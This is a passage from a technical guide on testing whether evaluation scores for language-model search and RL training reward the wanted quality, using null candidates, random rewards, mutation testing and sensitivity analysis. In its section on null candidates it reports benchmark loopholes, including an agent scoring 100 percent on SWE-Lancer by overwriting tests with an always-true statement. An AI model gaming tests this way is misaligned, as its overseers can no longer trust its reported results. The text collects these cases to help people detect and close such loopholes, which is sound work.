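This pass mark is less strict than a significance test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates how many questions it takes to detect a given difference with 80 percent probability. To detect a difference of 2 points when candidates get about half the questions right, the standard formula gives about 9,800 questions per candidate, or about 2,000 if the candidates answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.8. A search doesn't need that much certainty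 about each pair, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal candidates does little harm. Reporting that the final prompt is 2 points better does require that certainty, from a test on questions the search has not used.

For a search with several rounds, the calculation applies to one round at a time, with a smaller $\Delta$ and new estimates as the candidates change. Policy-gradient training can work with less reliable scores because each update averages over many answers. If the method only subtracts the mean reward, independent noise in the rewards makes the updates vary more but doesn't change their average direction, and larger batches reduce this variation.

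The formula also predicts an average, and a single run can do much worse. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) ran the same greedy program search ten times on each of three geometry problems. Several runs on two of the problems stalled at low scores, even though the evaluator was deterministic and so added no noise. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) reports that comparing search methods on one run each can lead to the wrong winner. If a search fails once with a score that passed the check, a few more runs from different starting points are a better next step than a larger test set.

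## Comparing with candidates that should fail and candidates that should succeed

A null comparison replaces one part of the search with something that can't contribute, which shows how much of a score is unearned. For example, if a candidate that does nothing scores 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, a candidate that scores 0.50 may look halfway to success but is only 0.12 better than nothing.

| Comparison | What changes | What a good result would mean |
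|---|---|---|
| Null candidate | An empty, constant, random or do-nothing candidate replaces a real one | The score gives credit for something other than the wanted quality |
| Null score | The whole optimization runs on random or shuffled scores | The gains don't depend on what the score measures |
| Null selection | The search ignores the scores when it chooses which candidates to build on | Following the score adds little to producing many candidates |

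Testing a null candidate usually takes one evaluation. The other two comparisons each take at least one more run of the search, so they are mainly worthwhile for teams that plan many runs or want to publish a result.

### Null candidates

τ-bench tests agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop by reading and changing a database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. These tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse. The benchmark counts a refusal as correct if the database stays the same, so an agent passes even if it never reads the request. An agent based on GPT-4o had solved 35 percent of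 the airline tasks, which is less than doing nothing.

A score like this can also lead a search the wrong way. Suppose 38 of 100 tasks are impossible. An agent that solves 20 of the other 62 and correctly refuses 15 of the impossible ones scores 35. A search that starts from a do-nothing agent, which scores 38, would reject the first agent even though it is much better.

Null candidates that do something can expose different faults from those that do nothing. In τ-bench, 2 percent of the airline tasks and 3.6 percent of the retail tasks only require the answer to contain certain text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites, gave credit for one type of attack whenever a SLEEP command appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated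 measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. A harmless query containing the word SLEEP would have been a good null candidate.

It therefore helps to try several null candidates, chosen according to how the evaluation works:

- an empty answer, or an agent that takes no action
- the same plausible answer to every question
- an answer that lists every option
- an answer with the right keywords and format but no content
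- random choices, averaged over several runs

The highest score among these is the floor, and it can be very high. In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues reported that giving the same answer to every prompt achieved a win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers.

At the other extreme, a do-nothing agent succeeded on 0 of 397 tasks in *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of requests that involve several simulated services, such as email and calendars. (The validation set as described has 396 tasks, so the check may have used a slightly different version.) The agent failed partly because every reference solution uses at least three different tools, and annotators had to write tasks that a randomly chosen strong model failed to solve without guidance.

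Their results also show roughly how often guessing succeeds. One set of tasks requires information that only the user has, such as a preferred time for dinner. In 29.5 percent of attempts at these tasks, the agent never consulted the user, and 4.7 percent of those attempts succeeded, usually because a default choice was right or the available files contained a hint. When the user replied, 50.5 percent of attempts succeeded. The agents decided when to ask, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the low success rate for guessing is reassuring.

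A low score for null candidates does not rule out every shortcut. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, agents had access to the files that held the tests. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100 percent without solving any task by replacing the tests with a statement that is always true, a flaw that running an agent that does nothing would not have revealed.

### Reference candidates and the usable range

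The do-nothing agent's score of 0 out of 397 in MultiVerse would prove nothing if no agent could pass. A checker that crashes on every answer would also give that agent zero. Ruling this out requires a reference candidate that is known to have the wanted quality and should score high.

Yang and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each task, replayed it automatically and made sure it passed every applicable check. In their main experiments, the agents also solved 394 of the 396 validation tasks at least once.

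References can reveal faults that null candidates can't. Zhu and colleagues examined OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, and found that 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered the measured performance of a leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points. A do-nothing agent would have failed these tasks before and after the change, but replaying a known solution, with its steps updated for the new pages, would have shown that correct work no longer passed. Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver for this purpose. Rerunning it before each search is sensible if the evaluation depends on anything outside the team's control.

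For coding tasks, there is a standard way to test both ends. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues used it in 2024 to build SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects:

1. Take the code as it was before the developers fixed the problem, add the tests that came with the fix, and run them.
2. Apply the developers' fix and run the tests again.
3. Keep the task only if at least one test fails in the first run and passes in the second.

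In SWE-bench, an agent's solution must pass the tests that the developers' fix changed from failing to passing, without breaking those that passed all along. The untouched code is the null candidate, and the developers' fix is the reference. This guarantees that the tests can distinguish no fix from a correct one, but a partly correct fix may still pass. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that agents passed the tests without a correct fix on 5.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked by hand.

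A test can also make the opposite error and reject a correct solution, even if it accepts another. In MultiVerse, a review of sampled disagreements estimated that one of the automatic checks had wrongly rejected 2.1 percent of attempts, although the reference solutions passed. Yang and colleagues then corrected the checks that were too strict. Two or three reference solutions that reach the goal in different ways test for this error better than one.

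With both ends known, a candidate's position in the usable range is

$$\frac{s - s_{\text{null}}}{s_{\text{ref}} - s_{\text{null}}},$$

where $s$ is its score and the other two are the scores of the null and reference candidates. With a null candidate at 0.38 and a reference at 1.00, a candidate at 0.50 has covered $0.12/0.62$, or 19 percent, of the range. If the reference scores only 0.60, the same candidate has covered 55 percent, and someone should find out why a known solution loses 0.40.

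The subtraction assumes that a candidate gets all the credit the null candidate gets, but it may not. In the earlier example of 100 airline-style tasks, one agent could score 50 by passing all 38 impossible tasks and 12 of the others, while a far more capable agent could score 50 by passing 5 impossible tasks and 45 of the others. Reporting results on the tasks that the null candidate passes separately from results on the rest would show the difference.

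A wide range also doesn't guarantee that there are scores in between. The all-or-nothing score for the four-dial lock has the widest possible range, but a search can't use it to tell which wrong combinations are closer to the right one. One way to check for intermediate scores is to damage a reference candidate in stages and score each version.

### Null scores

A null-score run repeats the whole optimization with scores that carry no information. If candidates improve about as much as they did with the real score, the original improvement is no evidence that the real score guided the search.

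In policy-gradient training, using coin-flip rewards as the null score can make the comparison unfair. When the model rarely solves a prompt, most groups of answers get identical true rewards and so give no reward signal. Coin-flip rewards almost always differ within a group, so the model gets many more updates. Shuffling the true rewards among the answers in each group avoids this, because every group keeps its number of successes. A constant reward is also useful, mainly for testing the code. It should give no reward signal, so if the model changes anyway, the cause must be a bug or another term in the training objective.

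*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the best-known null-score experiment, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, using GRPO with several kinds of reward. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards, which gave each answer a 1 with probability 0.5, still raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only certain incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points. Other probabilities, even 0.001, also raised accuracy, but with a probability of 0 every answer got the same reward and the model did not change.

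Someone who had only run the training with correct rewards would probably have credited those rewards with the whole 29.1-point gain. The null run, with random rewards, suggests that at most 7.7 points of the gain on this test required information about which answers were right. But random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models. Even for the Qwen model, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the model's training data.

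#### Why random rewards might help

Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. The first is that the model already had the ability and only needed to answer differently. Before training, 65 percent of Qwen's answers contained Python code, which the model wrote but could not run. Those answers were right 61 percent of the time, and the others only 28 percent. With random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6 percent. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, which raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 percent, about 70 percent of the gain from random rewards.

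Chandak, Goel and Prabhu went further and argued that many of these gains were illusory. They found that most of seven popular reinforcement learning papers had reported much lower starting accuracies than standard evaluations of the same models. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original did when properly evaluated. They mostly compared published numbers instead of running every model under the same conditions, so some of the discrepancies may come from different test settings. Even so, a null-score experiment should also include the untrained model, with a good prompt, as a comparison.

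Memorization is another possible explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly. Llama completed 3.8 percent and answered 2.4 percent correctly. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers, and traces this switch to particular layers of the network.

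Neither explanation accounts for why random rewards would favor good answers over bad ones. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out that under random rewards the policy gradient is zero on average, because no change to the model can raise the expected reward. Two algorithms that closely follow this gradient kept the model's accuracy flat, as expected. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. On a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted toward the option that was more likely at the start.

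Shao and colleagues attribute that drift to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so likely tokens can gain more than unlikely ones. This can help if the model's most common way of answering is also a good one. Without clipping, random rewards gave no robust improvement.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and turning it off often led to improvement. They also calculated that the main part of the update is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because with random rewards the main part points in a different direction each time and mostly cancels out, while even a small correction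 adds up over hundreds of updates if its direction is consistent. Their runs without clipping are better evidence, but Shao and colleagues found that such runs can improve or worsen by chance.

Chen and colleagues propose instead that accurate models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. In a group of $G$ answers of which $n_c$ are correct, they calculate that the correct answers lose an average credit of

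$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

This is exactly the total credit that the correct answers would have received with true rewards. Random rewards therefore give correct answers no advantage on average, however accurate the model is. The loss is small for a very accurate model because it would have learned little from true rewards either. This can explain why accurate models remain stable when trained with random rewards, but not why they improve.

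They did find gains in other models, including a version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger model. They acknowledge that the models used to make it also show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so this result does not rule out memorization. *Mirage or Method?* similarly concludes that surprising results of this kind depend on whether the model was strong at the task before training.

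#### A test with identical data

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from that of the training data. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and a later one with a little further training on more selective, task-focused data. They had each checkpoint produce a set of answers and gave those answers random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, with the same rewards, and repeated this 16 times. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

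| Source of answers | Model trained | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Average gain (points) | Average gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Early | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Early checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Later checkpoint | Early | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 | 11.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues also found gains on newly generated problems, which memorization can't easily explain.

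However, the largest gains come from the best of many runs. The jump from 13.5 to 80.0 percent accounts for nearly all of the average gain in its row, and the other 15 runs improved by only about 0.4 points on average. Picking the best run by its accuracy also uses the correct answers, which the random rewards were supposed to exclude. The last row is stronger evidence of an effect, since its average gain remains when the best run is left out.

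In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The model could not have learned to solve problems from random tokens, so it presumably learned to use what it already knew.

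*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this debate and describes the cause as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. When checking a score, the cause matters less than the size of the effect in the planned setup. A null-score run should therefore use the same model, prompts and algorithm as the real run. It should also be repeated with several random seeds, because chance can raise or lower the result of a single run. Adding a second model family and a test newer than both models makes it less likely that memorized answers or the peculiarities of one model determine the result.

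If random rewards work nearly as well as true ones, the true reward may still be good. The model may have learned something from the true rewards that it would have learned without them, while the test could measure little else. In that case, a harder or newer test is a better next step than a new reward.

### Null selection

An evolutionary search uses the score to choose which candidates become parents and to pick the winner at the end. Under null selection, the search still produces and scores candidates and returns the best one, but it doesn't use the scores to choose parents.

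Gideoni and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's test set. In each problem, a program produces an object, such as an arrangement of circles in a square, and the score is the quality of the object. They compared ShinkaEvolve, which chooses parent programs partly by score, with two simple baselines. Independent sampling asks a language model for a new program each time. Conditioned sampling produces programs in generations and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

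| Problem (better direction) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
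| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and conditioned sampling tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while conditioned sampling beat it on four and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so a record of four to three could easily be chance. The results show that ShinkaEvolve's selection brought no large, consistent advantage at this budget, but they don't show that ignoring the score is better.

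All three methods still needed the scores to choose the final program. Many programs also run a numerical search, trying many objects and returning the best, so the score can still guide the search inside a program when the outer loop doesn't use it. Even conditioned sampling selected programs in a crude way, since it dropped those that failed to run.

The ties have a simpler explanation. On the uncertainty inequality, the original formulation limited all three methods, and no way of choosing parents could have made up for that. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions more easily, all three improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482 with the same budget. On the kissing number, there was plenty of room for improvement, since AlphaEvolve had reached 593. It probably did so with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so a comparison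 at $20 may not predict what happens in a longer search.

ShinkaEvolve also differed from the baselines in more than selection. It used a mixture of stronger and cheaper Gemini models and often edited existing programs, while the baselines used only the strongest of those models and wrote complete programs. Any of these differences could have hidden a benefit from selection. Noisy scores were a likely reason that independent sampling also did well in the same researchers' experiment with agent scaffolds. Noise is a much less likely explanation here, because a program's output has an exact mathematical value.

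Building on earlier programs did clearly help in the mobile-network and CarRacing searches. But those comparisons don't isolate the effect of selection either, because seeing earlier programs may help even if nobody has picked the best ones.

To test selection alone, a team can compare its usual search system with an otherwise identical version that draws parents at random from all valid candidates. Each version needs several runs, and an evaluation on new data if the scores are noisy. If the usual version wins by more than the variation between runs of the same version, its selection is making use of the score. If the two perform equally well, independent sampling is worth trying as a faster alternative. It is easy to run in parallel, and in the mathematical experiments the simple baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

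## Removing and varying parts to see what moves the score

Two kinds of sweep show how a score behaves between its null and reference candidates, and which part of the evaluation produces the difference in their scores. The first damages a good candidate and keeps the scoring method fixed. The second varies the scoring method on the same set of candidates.

### Damaging a good candidate in steps

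Suppose a search will improve summaries of a long document, and the reference summary contains ten important facts. Deleting two facts at a time produces five more summaries, each clearly worse than the one before. The table gives invented scores from three evaluators.

| Facts left | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 95 | 80 | 62 | 41 | 23 | 5 |
| Evaluator 2 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
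| Evaluator 3 | 95 | 94 | 95 | 93 | 50 | 5 |

All three evaluators give 95 to the reference and 5 to the empty summary, so comparing only those two scores would not distinguish the evaluators. Evaluator 2 gives no credit for partial progress. Evaluator 3 could guide a search to a summary with four facts but hardly any further.

When a language model is the judge, it helps to damage answers in several ways, because the judge may detect one kind of damage and miss another. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes five: cutting off the end of an answer, shuffling its sentences, changing its numbers, deleting names, and repeating sentences. A severity setting controls how much of the answer is damaged, so cutting off the end at 0.5 removes the last half of the sentences. Repeating sentences makes an answer longer as well as worse, so a judge that prefers the repetitive version is rewarding length.

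Harmless changes need testing too, because a judge that marks down every edited answer would seem to detect all the damage. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines rewrites that make a good answer clearly wrong with changes to layout, wording and length that shouldn't affect the score. *MAWILE* (2026) also measures how often a judge changes its verdict on an unchanged answer. If a judge does this 20 percent of the time and changes its verdict on 20 percent of damaged answers, it may not be detecting the damage at all.

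The simplest way to damage a program or an agent is to remove one part, such as a function, a tool or an instruction. If the score stays the same, either the part is useless or the evaluation never exercises it. Someone has to look at the part to tell which.

A score that falls steadily as the damage increases is encouraging, but the damaged versions all come from a finished solution. A search builds up from poor candidates and may never produce anything like those damaged versions.

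### Mutation testing

Software engineers have used a systematic form of this check since the 1970s. Mutation testing starts with a correct program and makes many copies, called mutants, each with one small fault. A test suite "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) gives the usual measure:

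$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants that are not equivalent to the original}}.$$

Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and a mutant changes "50 or more" to "more than 50". Tests with orders of $30 and $80 pass on both versions. Only a test with an order of exactly $50 kills the mutant.

An equivalent mutant has different code from the original program but behaves the same, so no test can kill it. No algorithm can identify every such mutant, but *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats them as rare enough to ignore when calculating the score.

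If a search uses the test suite as its score, each surviving mutant is a wrong program that gets a perfect score. Such gaps are common when language models write the tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked coding agents to write test suites for 165 applications from their specifications, then checked the suites against mutants that each violated one requirement. The best agent's suites killed just over half of the mutants. Letting agents run a correct version of the application didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble designing tests rather than understanding the specification.

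Tests written by people have gaps as well. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the hand-checked set of 500 coding tasks:

1. A language model wrote new tests for each task, including tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran.
2. A model altered the developers' fix to produce mutants that still passed the original tests.
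3. Three models voted on whether each mutant was equivalent to the fix.
4. If a wrong mutant passed the new tests, a model wrote a test to catch it. If an equivalent one failed, a model loosened the test responsible.

One task required passwords to be converted to text, but the original test only tried a password that was already text, so 25 wrong patches passed. Across all the tasks, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed before, or 19.8 percent. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved the agent from first place to fifth. The new tests caught at least one bad patch in 251 tasks with the mutants, compared with 198 without them.

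Stronger tests can also reject correct work. Yu and colleagues found that some new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks demanded details specific to the developers' fix, and they corrected or removed these tests before reporting their results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks affected, not the share of valid patches that the tests would reject. Yu and colleagues also inspected 100 rejected patches by hand, and most had faulty logic (47) or were incomplete fixes (35).

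*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports an even higher figure for the same benchmark, with new tests overturning 26.8 percent of patches that had passed. A test counted if the patch failed it and the developers' fix passed it, so some of the rejected patches may have differed from the fix only in ways that the task allowed.

To catch overly strict tests, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) limits how many known-correct solutions the new tests may reject, and sets this limit before looking at training results. On one problem, the new tests caught many wrong programs and rejected almost no correct ones. On another, they caught a wrong program only by using inputs so large that most correct solutions ran out of time. On a third, they rejected 7.3 percentage points of the solutions labeled correct, and inspection showed that those solutions contained bugs.

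Mutation scores are useful only if test suites that catch artificial faults also catch real ones. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write about 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Across models, the best version of the measure correlated at 0.86 with the share of real bugs caught, though this is based on only 13 model settings. Among suites written by the same model, the correlation was weak. A mutation score can therefore help in choosing a model to write the tests, but it is a poor guide for choosing between that model's suites.

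The method also needs a correct program to start from. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models buggy code, some of the resulting tests required the buggy behavior.

### Weak tests as rewards

A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so averaging over more samples doesn't remove the error as it would with random noise. To measure the harm, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. Some runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and others used about 105 generated tests per task.

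Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The method is mutation testing with the model's own mistakes as the mutants, so it is especially relevant to a search that starts from that model.

The weak tests did little measurable harm. After 400 steps, the model trained on the generated tests was 0.2 percentage points ahead of the one trained on the weak tests on new tasks, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. Two other small models gave similar results. The generated tests were also imperfect, since Zhang could confirm only about 48 percent of the suspect programs as wrong.

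*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports much worse effects. Adding problems with weak tests, or with tests that rejected correct programs, made training settle early on a poor policy or collapse. Zhang's runs were short, and the rewarded mistakes, already common in the untrained model, didn't become more frequent. Those runs are weak evidence of what would happen in a longer run with a stronger model, which would have more opportunity to learn what the tests miss.

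### Changing the terms of the score

Many scores are weighted sums, and people tend to read the weights as the importance of each term. But a term can only affect the ranking if the candidates differ on it. Suppose a score for programs is 0.7 times correctness, plus 0.2 times speed, plus 0.1 times brevity, and each term lies between 0 and 1. If the terms vary independently, the share of the score's variance that comes from term $i$ is

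$$\frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight and $\sigma_i$ the term's spread in the pilot sample.

| Term | Weight | Spread | Weight × spread | Share of variance | Pairs reversed if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 1.3% | 4% |
| Speed | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 98.0% | 45% |
| Brevity | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.7% | 3% |

The correctness term has 70 percent of the weight but supplies about 1 percent of the score's variance. A program one standard deviation faster than average outscores one that is eight standard deviations more correct than average. A search using this score would mostly select for speed.

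The last column shows how often two candidates swap order when the term is removed. For normally distributed terms, this is $\arccos(\sqrt{1-\text{share}})/\pi$. Dropping speed reverses 45 percent of pairs, close to the 50 percent expected from shuffling the candidates. Doubling the weight on correctness to 1.4 reverses only about 4 percent, so adjusting that weight by hand would have little effect.

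In practice, nobody needs the formula. If the pilot stores every term separately, a few lines of code can recompute the totals and compare the rankings without any new evaluations:

1. Drop each term in turn.
2. Halve and double each weight.
3. Fix each term at its average value. In a sum, this gives the same ranking as dropping the term. If the terms are multiplied, setting one to zero would make every total zero, so fixing it at its average is the better test.

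For policy-gradient training of a language model, each term's spread should be measured across answers to the same prompt. It also matters whether that spread reflects real differences between answers or measurement noise. If speed measurements are mostly noise, the 98 percent of this score's variance that comes from speed is mostly noise too.

A term with a small share can still be necessary. Suppose the pilot programs average 0.95 on correctness and 0.5 on the other two terms, for a total of 0.815. A program that stops immediately without producing an answer might score 0 on correctness and 1 on both speed and brevity, for a total of 0.30. Without the correctness term, that program would beat the pilot average by 0.30 to 0.15. The term barely affects the ranking of the pilot programs, but it keeps the search away from useless ones. Adding a few null candidates to the comparison reveals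 such terms.

Correlated terms complicate the picture. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a dean who assesses staff with equal weights on publications, teaching and administration. They measure each term's influence by its squared correlation with the total. If publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, with no correlations, the influence is 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others. (The paper gives 0.016 for the last figure, but the three have to add up to 1.)

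Giving all three terms the same variance doesn't necessarily make them equally influential. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has an influence of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) warns that standardized, equally weighted terms contribute unequally when their correlations differ. Dropping one of two correlated terms may barely change the ranking, because the other contains most of the same information.

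### How reward-design systems use the terms

Some systems have automated this kind of inspection. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. In each round it wrote 16 functions, the system trained a robot controller on each, and GPT-4 revised the best. Each function had to report its terms separately, and GPT-4 received their values at intervals during training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum. Its instructions covered three situations:

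- If the success rate stayed near zero, it had to rewrite the whole reward.
- If a term's values barely changed during training, it should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding the term.
- If a term was much larger than the others, it had to rescale it.

The advice about unchanging terms resembles the variance check, but it relies on numbers that show whether training changed a term, not whether the term separates candidates beforehand. A term can also stay constant because the robot satisfies it from the start, as with a penalty for falling over that it never incurs. Getting these numbers took 400 training runs per task, with five rounds and five independent searches. Running random controllers can reveal the spread of each term without any training.

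Ma and colleagues tested the feedback by withholding the statistics on individual terms and giving GPT-4 only the task score. The average normalized score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 percent.

Newer evidence is less favorable to feedback on individual reward terms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reimplemented published systems in a common framework. Eight of the 12 that use feedback from trained controllers still give the language model statistics on each term. The researchers then switched on 30 design choices in up to three systems, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, including giving the model a summary of the feedback but not feedback on individual terms. The choice of language model may explain some of the difference from the Eureka result, since the main comparison used Claude Opus 5, which probably needs less help than the GPT-4 model used in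 Eureka.

*RDA* (2026) replaces the term statistics with image analysis of the robot's behavior, which can show how an attempt failed. But in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of videos agreed only weakly with the benchmark scores on tasks where success depended on things that are hard to see, such as contact force. Term values would be more informative for those tasks.

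Another system in the comparison, CARD, checks a reward before training on it. It stores successful and failed attempts from earlier rounds and skips any new reward that doesn't rank the successes above the failures. The check takes almost no compute once the attempts exist.

### When two parts help only together

Removing one part at a time can give the wrong impression when parts depend on each other. Suppose an agent scores 40 without three optional parts: a worked example in its prompt ($A$), a search tool ($B$), and instructions for using the tool ($C$). The example adds 10 points. The tool and its instructions add 20 points together and nothing separately. With each letter equal to 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent, the score is

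$$Y = 40 + 10A + 20BC.$$

The complete agent scores 70. Removing the example lowers the score by 10 points, removing the tool lowers it by 20, and removing the instructions lowers it by 20. These losses add up to 50, although the three parts together add only 30 points to the bare agent's score. But adding the tool or the instructions alone to the bare agent gains nothing, so a search that adds one part at a time and keeps only improvements would never find the combination.

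Redundant parts cause the reverse problem. If the agent has two search tools and either is enough, removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so each looks useless. Removing both would lower the score by the full 20 points.

These are one-at-a-time sweeps, which change each of $d$ parts once from a fixed starting point and take $d+1$ evaluations. Statisticians have developed methods that vary the starting point as well. The Morris method, from 1991, takes $r$ random walks through the possible combinations. Each walk starts at a random combination and changes every part once. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) defines the elementary effect of part $i$ as

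$$EE_i = \frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_d) - f(x_1,\dots,x_d)}{\Delta},$$

where $f$ is the score, $x_i$ the setting of part $i$ and $\Delta$ the size of the change. The method then summarizes each part's $r$ effects by the average of their absolute values, $\mu^*$, and their standard deviation, $\sigma$. Absolute values keep positive and negative effects from canceling out. A high $\mu^*$ means that the part matters, and a high $\sigma$ means that its effect depends on its own setting or on the other parts. Each walk uses most of its evaluations twice, so the total is $r(d+1)$. As *Equitable (d,m)-edge designs* (2013) notes, measuring every effect separately would take $2dr$.

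Sobol indices divide up the variance of the score when all the parts vary independently. The main index is the share of variance that part $i$ explains by itself, and the total index adds all the interactions it takes part in:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

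where $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the parts except $i$. For a weighted sum of independent terms, both indices equal the variance share in the earlier table.

In the agent example, if all eight combinations are equally likely, the score has a variance of 100. The worked example accounts for 25 of this. The tool alone accounts for another 25, because having it raises the average score by 10 points, and the instructions alone also account for 25. The remaining 25 comes from the interaction between the tool and the instructions, and it counts toward the total index of each.

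| Measure | Example ($A$) | Tool ($B$) | Instructions ($C$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed from the complete agent | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Gain when added to the bare agent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Morris $\mu^*$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Morris $\sigma$ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sobol main index | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Sobol total index | 25% | 50% | 50% |

The three parts look alike if you compare only $\mu^*$ or only the main index. The interaction shows up in $\sigma$ and in the gap between the total and main indices. Shapley values split each interaction equally among the parts involved, so here they would give 25 percent to the example and 37.5 percent to each of the others. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) recommends Shapley values for inputs that can't vary independently.

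Methods differ greatly in how many evaluations they need. According to *Different numerical estimators for main effect global sensitivity indices* (2016), a common way of estimating Sobol indices takes $N(d+2)$ evaluations, where $N$ is the number of random samples and $d$ is the number of inputs.

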